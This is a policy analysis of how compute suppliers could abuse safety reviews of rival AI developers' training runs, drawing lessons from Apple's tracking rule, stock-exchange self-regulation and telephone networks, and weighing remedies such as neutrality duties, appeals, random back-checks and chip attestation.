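Musk claimed the power to cut off a rival on safety grounds, but there is no public record of a compute supplier using such a power. In other industries, companies have policed their competitors for decades. Apple sets privacy rules for developers who compete with it for advertising money. American stock exchanges disciplined brokers that ran competing markets. Telephone companies decided what their rivals could connect to the network and how soon their rivals' customers got repairs.

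### Apple's rule on tracking

Apple decides which apps its App Store carries and also sells advertising there. Many developers sell advertising inside their own apps, and they earn more when advertisers can recognise the same person across apps. Apple gives every device an Identifier for Advertisers (IDFA) that allows this recognition. Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) rule has required other companies' apps to show a prompt, largely written by Apple, before they can use the identifier. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) explains that an app loses access to the identifier if the user asks it not to track.

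About 500 reviewers check that apps follow Apple's rules, according to the Italian competition authority's full decision in AGCM's *Bollettino Settimanale* (2025). The weather app Il Meteo told the authority that Apple had rejected its updates more than once because reviewers could not find the prompt. A small developer said its rejection notices gave little more than the number of the guideline it had broken, and that it understood the problem only after several rejections. Developers can ask for an explanation and appeal to a review board, but the update has to wait in the meantime.

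Apple treated its own advertising differently. At first it did not ask users of its own apps for consent, and France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, fined it for this. In September 2021 it introduced a separate prompt for its own personalised advertising.

| | Prompt in other companies' apps | Apple's prompt for its own advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Asks to "track" the user across other companies' apps and websites | Offers "personalised ads" and says Apple does not track the user |
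| First button | Refuse | Turn on |
| Reach | One app | All Apple's apps |
| Introduced | April 2021 | September 2021 |

Developers also had to ask users for consent twice. European privacy law already required them to obtain consent, which they usually did through their own prompt, and Apple's prompt did not satisfy that law. Users had to agree both times, but a single refusal was final. The German competition authority, Bundeskartellamt (2025), counted up to four consecutive dialogues in other companies' apps and at most two in Apple's.

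### What the rule did to advertisers and to Apple

Before the rule, 20–25% of Italian iPhone users had blocked the identifier in their phone's settings, according to Apple's figures. Afterwards, by Apple's own estimate, 45–50% of users agreed to the new prompt, so at least half refused. Meta, which brought the Italian complaint, reported that it could use the identifier for only 25–30% of its Italian iPhone users, compared with 85–90% for the equivalent on Android phones, which have no second prompt. Il Meteo said that 75–80% of its users refused Apple's prompt but that about as many refused its own, so Apple was not responsible for every low figure.

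*A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) cites research that found revenue declines of 8% to 40% at affected companies. Small publishers suffered most, according to *Targeted advertising*, the French competition authority's account of its decision. They depend mostly on data collected elsewhere, while large platforms can target advertising with data from their own services.

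Apple's gain is harder to measure. Its share of iPhone app installations that came from advertising rose from just over 20% in April 2021 to 60% that September, according to figures from the analytics firm Branch cited in the Italian decision. The yearly growth rates in the decision imply that Apple's advertising revenue in Italy rose about 168% between 2020 and 2022, then only about 3% over the next two years. (The decision's text puts the first rise at 190%, which does not match its table.) Some of this growth would probably have happened without the rule, because Apple's total Italian revenue also grew by about 40% between 2020 and 2022, and Apple began selling advertising in new parts of the App Store a month after the rule took effect.

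Apple had another possible motive. It often takes a commission when users pay for an app but usually gets no share of advertising revenue, so it would gain if developers started charging, though few did. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) describes a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, which found that the rule made an app only 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price.

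### Whether privacy justified it

Apple says the rule protects users beyond what the law requires. Its advertising does differ from its competitors' because Apple doesn't combine data across companies. It sorts users into groups of at least 5,000 and keeps their account identifiers off its advertising servers. German data protection authorities did not think the law required the rule, but they viewed it favourably and noted that some publishers were not fully complying with privacy law.

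Yet Apple had also written the definition of "tracking". The Bundeskartellamt pointed out that it covered only data combined across companies, which excluded Apple's own combining of data from the App Store, Apple accounts and Apple devices. A compute supplier could similarly set a review threshold that excludes its own activities.

Users may also have gained less than the prompt implied. *The PET Paradox* (2024) cites research showing that the rule did not significantly reduce the tracking software built into iPhone apps, and that developers found ways around it. In tests described in *Poor Privacy Practices Of The Apple App Store* (2026), the App Store placed advertisements on an iPhone without asking the user or offering a way to opt out. This suggests that Apple has been less strict with itself than with other developers, although the practice did not involve tracking across companies.

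None of the competition authorities objected to stronger privacy protection itself. The French authority asked the CNIL whether Apple could have achieved the same protection with less harm to developers. The CNIL replied that a few small changes would make a second consent prompt unnecessary. Italy's privacy regulator gave similar advice, and AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority fines Apple over 98 million euro* (2025) concluded that the rule was disproportionate because Apple could have let developers obtain consent in a single step. The competition authorities could judge whether a less harmful design was available without deciding whether Apple was sincere, which is useful when a company has both legitimate and selfish reasons for a rule.

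### Four years to a fine

Advertising and media associations complained to the French authority in October 2020, before the rule took effect. In March 2021 the authority declined to suspend the rule, and four years later it fined Apple €150 million without telling it exactly what to change. Apple appealed, and in January 2026 a Paris judge refused to suspend the rule while the appeal was pending, according to MacRumors' *Apple Can Still Offer a Key iPhone Privacy Feature in France* (2026). Italy fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025. The two fines equal about six hours of Apple's worldwide revenue in 2024.

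Germany accepted binding commitments instead of imposing a fine or finding a violation. Apple will remove the word "tracking" and a warning hand symbol from the prompt, make the two prompts more alike and let developers combine Apple's prompt with their own. Developers will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, instead of a sentence or two. The commitments last seven years, and an independent trustee will monitor them and mediate disputes. Poland ordered similar changes in October 2026. Warsaw Business Journal's *UOKiK intervenes in Apple’s App Tracking Transparency policy* (2026) reports that Apple must also appoint an independent liaison officer to handle publishers' complaints.

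The decision did not fully satisfy either the complainants or privacy advocates. The German advertising association ZAW (2026) saw both strengths and weaknesses in it and said it gave companies a substantial basis for claiming damages. Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, argued that the decision would weaken a warning that had protected users well. Regulators can make a check more equal by weakening it for everyone, which would sometimes be the wrong choice for a safety check.

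### Stock exchanges that policed their competitors

American stock exchanges disciplined their members long before Congress required them to. The 1934 law that imposed this duty also put the exchanges under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokers who traded outside the exchanges got a similar body in 1939, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). Such self-regulatory organisations write rules, inspect brokers' records and watch trading for signs of fraud. They can fine, suspend or expel a member.

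The NASD also went into business in 1971, when it opened Nasdaq, an electronic market in which dealers called market makers posted the prices at which they would buy and sell a share. The dealers earned the spread between the two prices and had a lot of influence within the NASD.

In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) examined 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, but for 70 of the shares dealers almost never quoted odd eighths (one-eighth, three-eighths, five-eighths or seven-eighths). This kept the spread at a quarter of a dollar or more, and Christie and Schultz suspected that the dealers were colluding. When newspapers reported the findings in May 1994, dealers in several of the largest shares suddenly began quoting odd eighths, and spreads in those shares fell by nearly half.

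The SEC investigated the NASD and reported in 1996 that it had overlooked signs that dealers, its most powerful members, were coordinating their prices, reporting trades late and failing to honour the prices they posted. The SEC also found that the NASD had been unusually strict with firms that cost these dealers money by using Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders to trade against dealers who were slow to update their prices. The NASD had devoted disproportionate effort to investigating these firms and had made it harder for them to become members.

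The NASD soon had a more direct conflict of interest. During the 1990s, electronic networks such as Instinet and Island began matching orders in Nasdaq shares. They competed with Nasdaq for trades, but because the law treated them as brokers, they had to belong to the NASD, which owned Nasdaq. When Nasdaq planned a new trading system called SuperMontage, the networks feared it would draw orders away from them. The SEC approved the system in 2001 on condition that the NASD provide another place for the networks to display their prices. Island reduced its dependence on Nasdaq in 2002, when it began reporting its trades through the Cincinnati Stock Exchange.

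### From the NASD to FINRA

The NASD separated regulation from its Nasdaq market in stages. In 1996 it moved regulation into a subsidiary with its own board, and in 2000 it began selling Nasdaq to outside investors. Nasdaq won approval as an exchange in 2006, and the NASD gave up control of it. The following year, the NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokers to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA doesn't own an exchange, so it has much less to gain from favouring one.

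Specialists at the NYSE, the firms that managed trading in each stock on the exchange floor, were supposed to put customers' orders before their own. In 2005 the SEC found that the exchange had failed to police the specialists properly between 1999 and 2003, when their improper trading cost customers more than $158 million.

It is hard to tell how much the separation improved enforcement. Spreads fell in 1994 because of publicity, two years before the NASD reorganised. In 1997, new SEC rules made dealers show the public better prices offered by their customers or on the electronic networks, and spreads fell by about 30% (Barclay and colleagues, 1999). These rules gave competitors a fairer chance to attract customers, regardless of who regulated the market.

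Separation also left some conflicts in place. Exchanges are still legally responsible for policing their own markets, although they can hire FINRA to do much of the work. In 2016 the NYSE took back a large part of that work. Exchanges also sell fast data feeds to the brokers they regulate. In 2012 the NYSE paid $5 million to settle SEC charges that it had sent prices to customers of its own feeds before sending them to the public feed. This was the SEC's first financial penalty against an exchange.

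FINRA depends on fees from the brokers it regulates, and some of its board members come from the industry. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) predict that an organisation acting for its members will enforce rules less strictly than customers would like. In their model, the threat of government enforcement makes the organisation stricter, because its members would rather face their own investigators than the government's. Creating FINRA thus did more to remove the regulator's motive to harm a competing market than its motive to be lenient.

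### When AT&T said rivals' equipment could harm the network

For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the American telephone network and also made telephones. It did not let customers attach other companies' equipment, arguing that such equipment could damage the network or injure repair workers. AT&T objected even to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that other people in the room could not hear the caller. A federal court ruled against AT&T in 1956.

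In 1968 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) also rejected AT&T's ban on the Carterfone, which linked telephone calls to two-way radios. AT&T then let customers connect rivals' equipment, but only through a protective device that they had to rent from the telephone company and that AT&T's own telephones did not need.

A badly designed device could in fact put too high a voltage on the line, but the FCC found a way to prevent this without letting AT&T decide which devices could connect. In 1975 it replaced the protective device with technical standards and a registration scheme, which also covered the telephone companies' own equipment. Laboratories could test a telephone against published electrical limits, so neither AT&T nor its competitors had to judge whether it was safe.

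### Whether local telephone companies obstructed rivals

The break-up of AT&T in 1984 left regional Bell companies with most of the local networks and barred them from the long-distance business. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required them to lease parts of those networks to competitors. In return, a Bell company could sell long-distance calls in a state once regulators agreed it had opened its local network there. The prospect of approval gave the company a reason to help its rivals, at least until it received permission.

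GTE, another large local telephone company, had similar duties but could already sell long-distance calls, so it had nothing to gain by helping its rivals. Mini (2001), in *The Role of Incentives for Opening Monopoly Markets*, compared how GTE and the Bell companies dealt with new competitors and found GTE less cooperative. GTE might have differed from the Bell companies in other ways, but the result is what the theory of sabotage predicts.

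Once a Bell company entered the long-distance market, it had a motive to give competing long-distance companies worse connections to its local customers. Doing this on a large scale might have raised customers' bills. Hausman, Leonard and Sidak (2002), in *Does Bell Company Entry into Long-Distance Telecommunications Benefit Consumers?*, compared states where a Bell company had entered with states where it had not. Average long-distance bills were 9% lower in New York and 23% lower in Texas, where Bell companies had entered. Competitors also had a larger share of local service in the states with Bell entry. The study did not directly measure how Bell companies treated their rivals, so it cannot rule out discrimination too small to outweigh the benefit of another competitor.

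It can be hard to tell sabotage from incompetence, as a dispute in New York showed. In December 1999, Bell Atlantic became the first Bell company to win permission to sell long-distance service in its own region. Within weeks, competitors complained that its systems were losing their orders or failing to acknowledge them. In March 2000 it agreed to pay the government $3 million, and state regulators had it credit $10 million to its competitors. The timing looked suspicious because the company had just obtained the permission it wanted, but a new ordering system could also have failed under a sudden rise in orders. The credits compensated competitors whatever the cause, so regulators did not need to prove intent.

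### Measuring equal service

State regulators measured how well the local companies served their rivals. Each month, a company reported how long it took to confirm an order, install a line and repair a fault. It also reported how many appointments it missed and how often a fault returned within 30 days. Regulators compared these results with the company's service to its own customers, or with a fixed target if it didn't provide them the same service.

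To allow for chance, many plans used a version of the z-test:

**z = (rivals' average − own average) ÷ [s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]**

Here s is the standard deviation of the company's results for its own customers, a measure of how much those results vary, n₁ is the number of its own cases, and n₂ is the number of rivals' cases. If z was above 1.645, the company failed, because equal treatment would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time. The test left out the variation in rivals' results, which an ordinary test would include, so a company could not hide slow repairs by making its service to rivals erratic as well.

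Suppose a company repairs 4,000 of its own customers' lines in an average of 20 hours, with a standard deviation of 15 hours, and 400 of its rivals' lines in an average of 22 hours. Then z = 2 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 2.5, and the company fails over a difference of two hours. If it had repaired only 20 of its rivals' lines, with the same averages, z would be about 0.6 and it would pass.

The same test would reveal little about reviews of frontier training runs. Suppose a compute supplier reviews 20 of its own runs in an average of 10 days, with a standard deviation of 6 days, and four of a rival's runs in an average of 14 days. The formula is only a rough guide with so few cases, but it gives a z of about 1.2, so the supplier passes. The supplier would fail only if the rival's average wait were at least about 5.4 days longer than the supplier's own.

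Even in telephone service, the figures had to be interpreted carefully. A company that reported 100 measures would fail about five of them each month by chance, so some plans excused a few failures. Companies could also exclude delays that the customer had caused, which gave them a reason to blame the customer. A compute supplier could similarly exclude the time it spent waiting for a rival to answer a question.

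### How closely the cases match compute

The table compares the three industries with a supplier's decision on whether to hold a customer's frontier training run.

| Case | Can outsiders observe the check? | How often does it happen? | How severe is an error? | Can the rival leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's tracking rule | Anyone can see the prompt, but not the reviewers' reasoning | With each new app or update | Lost advertising revenue, or a delayed or removed app | Only by giving up iPhone users |
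| Stock exchanges | Trades leave records, but investigations are mostly confidential | Continuous monitoring and regular inspections | From a small fine to expulsion, or undetected fraud | It can move some trading, but still needs a regulator |
| Telephone networks | Regulators can measure repairs and installations | Thousands of times a month | Usually one customer's poor service | Only by building its own lines |
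| Holding a training run | Mostly not, because the data and the reasons are confidential | Perhaps a few times a year | Tens of millions of dollars in idle chips, or a dangerous model | Yes, but replacing large capacity is slow and expensive |

Stock exchanges are the closest comparison. They had a public duty to police their customers, saw those customers' confidential records and could put them out of business. But the SEC had legal authority over the exchanges, including the power to demand their records and hear appeals. In 2024 a federal appeals court went further, barring FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. No agency has comparable powers over a compute supplier's safety decisions. Exchanges also oversaw many brokers, so investigators had far more cases to compare than a handful of frontier developers would provide.

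Apple's rule is closer to the safety conditions that a supplier writes into its own terms of service, because no law required it and Apple decided what it covered. Regulators could compare the two prompts and count how many users refused, but they would find it much harder to compare two confidential reviews of different models. A supplier's mistakes may also be harder to correct. Apple can usually remove an app that tracks people after letting it through, but a supplier may be unable to recall a dangerous model once someone has copied and released it.

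Telephone repairs are a good comparison for a cloud company's routine work, such as identity checks, requests for capacity and repairs to failed chips. A large cloud company handles enough of these for a regulator to compare response times. The comparison fails when the company has to judge whether a training run is dangerous, because two runs are rarely as alike as two broken telephone lines. AT&T's protective device is a closer parallel to that judgment, since AT&T also cited a technical danger. But engineers could agree on a safe voltage, and there is no equally precise limit for what an AI model should be able to do.

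Frontier developers can leave their compute provider more easily than most of the companies in these cases could leave their gatekeepers, so leniency is a greater risk in compute. Apple and the telephone companies could enforce a strict rule without losing many customers to a more lenient competitor.

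## Rules and designs that limit an integrated supplier's discretion

The New York telephone company that lost its rivals' orders answered to two regulators. A compute supplier that paused a rival's training run on safety grounds would have no such regulator, so the rival would have to rely on its contract or on general competition law.

### Refusing to deal with a rival in American law

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids a company to monopolise a market or attempt to, but it doesn't normally oblige a company, even a monopolist, to do business with a competitor. The best-known exception is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* Aspen Skiing owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and Highlands owned the fourth. For years they had sold a joint ticket and divided the revenue according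 to use. Aspen Skiing ended the arrangement. It then refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets, even at the full retail price, and one of its officials explained that "we will not support our competition".

Highlands' share of skiing at Aspen fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. A jury put its losses at $2.5 million, which the court tripled under antitrust law, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The trial judge had told the jury that the refusal was legal if the company had "valid business reasons" for it. A compute supplier that cut off a rival it called dangerous would rely on that phrase.

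The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the exception in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004), which grew out of the New York dispute. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T complained that Verizon, formerly Bell Atlantic, handled its own customers' orders before its rivals'. The Court rejected the claim and described *Aspen* as "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. The ski company in that case had abandoned a voluntary and presumably profitable arrangement, and had refused Highlands a product it sold to everyone else. Verizon, by contrast, shared its network only because a law forced it to, at a price based on cost, so its reluctance revealed little about its motives.

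The Court also thought that antitrust law added little where regulators already supervised a company, and that judges might mistake ordinary technical failures for sabotage. The Court reaffirmed the decision five years later, and Creighton and Jacobson (2012) note that some would say it went further.

A supplier that cut off a rival developer would look more like the ski company than like Verizon, because it chose to rent to the rival and rents similar capacity to the public. But the developer would have to prove that the supplier has monopoly power. Courts rarely find it in a company with less than half of a market, and Amazon, the largest cloud company, has about a quarter of the cloud market. The developer could argue that very large AI clusters are a separate market, but it would need evidence of who controls them. A claim of attempted monopolisation requires a realistic chance that the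 supplier will gain a monopoly, which SpaceX would hardly have with Grok.

Motive would be difficult to prove too. In Aspen, the company's willingness to lose sales suggested that it expected to gain later from a weaker competitor. When compute is scarce, a supplier may be able to rent a rival's machines to someone else at the same price or higher, and so lose no revenue. The best evidence of a bad motive would therefore be missing when a cut-off was most tempting. SpaceX could also point out that Anthropic had agreed to let either side leave without giving a reason.

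A supplier acting alone could probably cite safety as a valid business reason for refusing a customer, since it might fear lawsuits or damage to its reputation if the customer's model caused harm. Companies acting together have a weaker defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The right to refuse a customer generally depends on deciding independently, so Amazon, Google and Microsoft would run a greater legal risk if they agreed to turn away the same developer. This complicates safety policy, because without such an agreement a developer refused by one supplier can go to the next.

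Antitrust cases are also slow. Highlands sued in 1979, and the Supreme Court decided the case six years later. Courts can issue emergency orders sooner. When Apple threatened to cut off Epic Games' access to its developer tools in August 2020, a judge blocked the cutoff eleven days after Epic sued, but did not make Apple restore Epic's game *Fortnite* to the App Store. A developer might get similar temporary protection if it could show it was likely to win or at least had a serious case.

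Because of the Verizon decision, courts may be less willing to let a developer bring an antitrust claim over a supplier's safety checks once a regulator supervises those checks. The telephone law in that case expressly preserved antitrust claims, but the Court held that it created no new ones. A safety law would therefore need to ban biased checks itself and provide a way to challenge them.

### Cloud cases in Europe and Britain

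European and British regulators have been scrutinizing cloud companies more directly. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure became the first cloud "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that regulates the largest digital platforms, on 8 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. The Commission opened its investigations in November 2025 and reached a preliminary view in June 2026. The two companies have six months to comply.

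The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires gatekeepers to let customers switch between software services and move their data, and gatekeepers that don't comply can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover. But Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, notes that few of the DMA's other articles were written with cloud computing in mind. A third investigation is still examining whether the law can deal with unfair practices in cloud markets.

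Article 6(2) of the DMA could help with confidentiality, because it already forbids a gatekeeper to compete with its business users by using non-public data that they generate on its platform. If Amazon used a European developer's cloud records to plan its Nova models, it would probably break this rule. But the DMA does not say how a gatekeeper should judge a suspicious training run. It covers only services offered to businesses established in the EU or to users located there, so it may not reach an American developer training a model in an American data centre. Google's cloud and SpaceX are not designated under the DMA.

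Britain has so far relied mainly on voluntary changes. In July 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow it to impose binding rules on them. Each had up to 40% of British spending on cloud services. In March 2026, the CMA's board instead accepted promises from both companies to drop the fees they charged departing customers for moving data and to make their clouds work better together (*Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026). Tech Policy Press points out that these commitments are not binding.

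By October the companies had dropped the fees and connected their data centres directly to competitors', starting with Google's (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The CMA wanted further changes, such as easier management of logins across clouds, and plans another update in spring 2027. It has not ruled out a full investigation (Reuters, *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers*, 2026). In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on access management and on Kubernetes, software for running applications across many machines (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026). A separate investigation covers Microsoft's business software, with an outcome due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

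Neither the European nor the British measures set rules for safety checks. They could help a developer indirectly by making it easier to leave a hostile supplier, but data transfer fees were never a frontier developer's main obstacle to leaving. Finding another 30,000 chips would be much harder. The 18.5 trillion tokens in the earlier training example would take up about 74 terabytes at four bytes each, and moving them at $0.09 a gigabyte, a typical list price, would cost less than $7,000.

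### A general duty to treat customers equally

Neutrality laws go further than switching rules because they restrict how a supplier treats its existing customers. American law has imposed such duties on railways since 1887 and on telephone companies since 1934. Ramzanali proposes a neutrality law for cloud companies that would forbid discrimination in access, price or quality between "similarly situated" customers who want to use the service lawfully and reasonably. It would also ban practices such as giving preferred customers priority for scarce capacity and using non-public data to copy a customer's product. Cloud companies would have to publish their policies on pricing, allocating resources and denying service.

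Such a rule would have helped the start-ups that lost their place in the queue to a large AI partner. It would also require a supplier that imposed a safety condition on one developer to explain why it did not impose it on others. But frontier developers are rarely in identical situations, and a supplier could argue that a risky training run is not a reasonable use of its service. The law would also need to count the supplier's own model team as a customer, or the rule might not stop the supplier from favouring that team.

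Some of Ramzanali's bans would have large side effects. He would prohibit discounts for committed spending, which are common in the long contracts that help suppliers plan and pay for new data centres. Rey and Tirole's model shows that equal terms for all customers can also help a supplier keep its prices high.

Besanson's Neutral Inference proposal, written for companies that sell access to AI models, has four parts. Quality parity would stop a company from giving competitors' applications slower or less reliable service than its own. Routing transparency would reveal how an AI assistant chooses which service to send a user to. Non-discrimination would require fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, an idea borrowed from patent licensing. Tier transparency would require a company that kept its best model for selected customers to explain the restriction and how it might end.

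For compute, parity would mean comparable waiting times and equal access to new chips. Tier transparency would apply to a supplier that reserved its newest hardware for "trusted" developers. Routing matters less when a developer rents machines directly, but could matter in marketplaces where cloud companies sell Claude alongside their own models. Besanson suggests that rules like these could bring net benefits of tens of billions of dollars a year. The figure is only illustrative and depends on the same uncertain inputs as the model's company estimates.

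Any neutrality rule needs an exception for real danger, and the exception's wording may matter more than the rule. The American Choice and Innovation Online Act, a 2021 House bill that never became law, would have allowed some discrimination to protect users' privacy. The platform would have had to prove with clear and convincing evidence that its conduct was necessary, narrowly tailored and not a pretext. A compute law could apply a similar test to safety. The supplier would then have to justify treating a developer differently, whereas under the Sherman Act the developer has to prove a violation.

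### Leaving the supplier less to decide

A supplier has fewer opportunities for bias if a public body sets the thresholds. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. Both laws place their duties on developers, but a government could set a threshold for suppliers in the same way. It would also have to set the utilisation rate used to estimate operations.

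A public threshold stops a supplier from setting its own threshold to catch only its rivals, though the supplier can still lobby for one that does. Thresholds based on computation also become outdated as developers learn to get more capability from less computation, and a model below the threshold can still be dangerous. If the government allows suppliers to investigate smaller runs that look suspicious, they regain much of their discretion.

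Another safeguard is to require the supplier to report suspicious activity but bar it from acting on its suspicions. The customer's work would continue unless the regulator intervened. This would remove the $84 million cost of an unjustified two-week hold, and a fine for failing to report would make it more expensive for the supplier to stay silent.

Banking shows the risks of requiring suppliers to report suspicious customers. American banks and other financial businesses filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 financial year, partly because missing a case is riskier for them than reporting an innocent customer. Compute suppliers would have far fewer large customers, but they might still report every unusual job by a competitor. Banks also may not tell customers about these reports. Similar secrecy would do little immediate harm to a developer while its machines keep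 running, but if a regulator stops them, the developer needs to know why in order to respond.

If a supplier had to review its own models under the same rules as its customers' models, it would have a reason to keep reviews short. It would still have little reason to report itself to the government, so an outside reviewer would have to examine the supplier's own runs, using billing and power records that its model team could not edit.

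### Keeping the safety team separate

A firewall is meant to keep the safety team's information away from the people who build and sell the supplier's models. The safety team would need separate files, access records inspected by someone outside the team, and a waiting period before its staff could move to the model business. The rules would also have to cover automated systems, because Amazon's retail business got much of its information about its sellers through software.

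Firewalls work poorly at the top of a company. A chief executive who decides how to divide chips between customers and the company's own models needs to know when customers will want chips. The supplier could give senior managers only combined figures, but if it has just two or three large customers, these may still reveal each customer's plans.

A firewall also doesn't change who employs the staff behind it. Wall Street banks had barriers between the analysts who recommended shares and the bankers who earned fees from the companies being recommended. Regulators nonetheless found that banking business had influenced the research, and in 2003 ten firms agreed to a settlement of about $1.4 billion that barred them from basing analysts' pay on investment-banking revenue. A compute supplier would need a similar rule against basing its safety staff's pay on profits from its own models or on revenue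 from renting compute to the customers they check.

### Reasons, appeals and notice

If someone stops a training run, the developer should receive written reasons and be able to appeal quickly. Without reasons, it may have to guess what was wrong, as one small developer did with Apple's rejection notices. Written reasons also commit the supplier to an explanation early, so it cannot substitute a better one later. The supplier might withhold details that would help the developer evade future checks, but it could give them to the appeal panel in private.

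The two-week hold in the earlier example costs $6 million a day in idle chips. A panel that decided in three days would reduce the total from $84 million to $18 million. The harder question is whether the run should stay paused during those three days. Suppose letting it continue could cause $10 billion of harm. Pausing it is worthwhile if the chance of that harm is above:

**$18 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.18%**

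Even a weak suspicion can therefore justify a short pause if the possible harm is large enough. This is a good reason to allow such pauses, but it would also make abusive ones easy to defend. Requiring the supplier to waive rent while the machines were idle would stop it from being paid for a delay it caused, but would also discourage justified pauses. A public fund could compensate developers for honest mistakes, and the supplier would pay only when the panel found that it had broken the rules.

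A fast panel would need people who understand AI training and have no stake in either company. Few people meet both conditions, and some of the best-qualified candidates work for the outside evaluators that developers already use.

Notice before a cut-off gives the developer time to find other machines. The 90 days in the SpaceX contracts are useful in a commercial disagreement but far too long in an emergency. A law could require at least 90 days' notice to end a contract and allow an immediate stop only on a regulator's order. Notice doesn't help much if no other supplier has spare capacity. A supplier could also avoid a safety appeal by ending the contract for "commercial" reasons. To make this harder, the law could require the supplier to give the regulator its reasons for ending a contract within, say, six months of a safety dispute.

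### Checking the checker

Appeals protect developers from harsh decisions, but no developer will appeal a lenient one. Random back-checks can catch leniency. In Gujarat, for example, technical staff repeated some of the auditors' pollution measurements. For compute, inspectors could re-examine a random sample of customers' large jobs, including those the supplier never flagged as suspicious. They would need to draw the sample from billing records, because a supplier that wanted to hide a violation would leave it out of its safety files.

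The chance of catching one concealed violation is equal to the share of jobs that inspectors re-examine, if they always recognise it and nobody else would find it. In the earlier example, the supplier with a 13.4% stake would lose $1.64 billion by reporting its customer. Dividing this by the chance of discovery gives the penalty needed to make honesty pay:

| Share of jobs re-examined | Penalty needed |
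|---|---|
| 10% | $16.4 billion |
| 25% | $6.6 billion |
| 50% | $3.3 billion |
| 100% | $1.64 billion |

Frontier runs are rare enough for inspectors to re-examine all of them, and the table suggests that they should. A small office could review a few dozen files a year, whereas fines of several billion dollars are difficult to impose. Inspectors and suppliers would still disagree about borderline cases, so disagreement should not automatically lead to a fine.

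Published statistics on holds and delays would let outsiders see patterns that no single developer could. One supplier would have too few cases for a reliable comparison. If five suppliers each reviewed 20 runs by rivals and 20 of their own a year, collecting the roughly 200 cases per group needed in the earlier example would take two years. The combined figures would then show whether rivals fared worse across the industry, but not which supplier was responsible. Publishing the figures too soon could also reveal a developer's plans. The public could get combined figures after perhaps a year, while the regulator received every case immediately.

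### Confirming one fact without seeing the rest

All these rules still require someone to look at information a developer would rather keep secret. Confidential computing, which processes data in a protected area of the chip, could reduce how much of it the supplier has to see.

A protected chip can also prove what software it is running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. When a program starts, the chip calculates a short fingerprint, or hash, of its code and signs it with a key that only a genuine chip should have. Changing even one character of the code would change the fingerprint. Anyone can compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program and check the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate.

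Suppose a regulator wanted to know whether a training run had used more than 10²⁶ operations. The regulator and the developer could agree on a small counting program and publish its fingerprint. The program would run beside the training software inside the protected area, count the operations, and give the supplier a signed "yes" or "no" without revealing the data, the model or the exact total. The same method could confirm that a developer had run a particular safety test on a particular version of a model, but not that the test was a good one.

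Technology that protects a customer's data is already sold commercially, but proving facts about a whole frontier training run is still mostly a research problem. Nvidia's H100, which reached data centres in 2022 and 2023, was its first GPU with a confidential mode, and Microsoft began offering it to all Azure customers in 2024. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin systems would protect a whole rack of 72 GPUs. A training run on 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 such racks, and the counting program would have to cover all of them and the connections between them.

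A signature covers only the machines that took part, so a developer could do some of the training elsewhere and bring in a partly trained model. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way around this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model during training, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. An inspector could later repeat short stretches of the training to check the record.

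People with physical access to the machines may also be able to defeat the protection. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They attached less than $1,000 of equipment to a server's memory and extracted keys that Intel and AMD processors use to sign their measurements. They could then make it appear that an Nvidia GPU was protecting a program when it was not. The chip companies generally do not promise protection against such physical attacks.

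In a rented data centre, the supplier has physical access to the hardware. A supplier that competes with the developer might use that access to read the developer's secrets, and one that owns part of the developer might help the developer fake a signature. Someone also has to confirm that the chips are genuine. Nvidia would do this for its GPUs, although it owns shares in several developers, and Google would do it for the chips it designs and rents to Anthropic. An independent laboratory could inspect the hardware and keep its own list of genuine chips, but that would take time to set up.

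### Moving the judgement to a federal regulator

Most of the safeguards above depend on a public body to set thresholds, receive reports and decide whether a run should stop. The United States does not yet have one with those powers. Three proposals in Congress would create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026. Each would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

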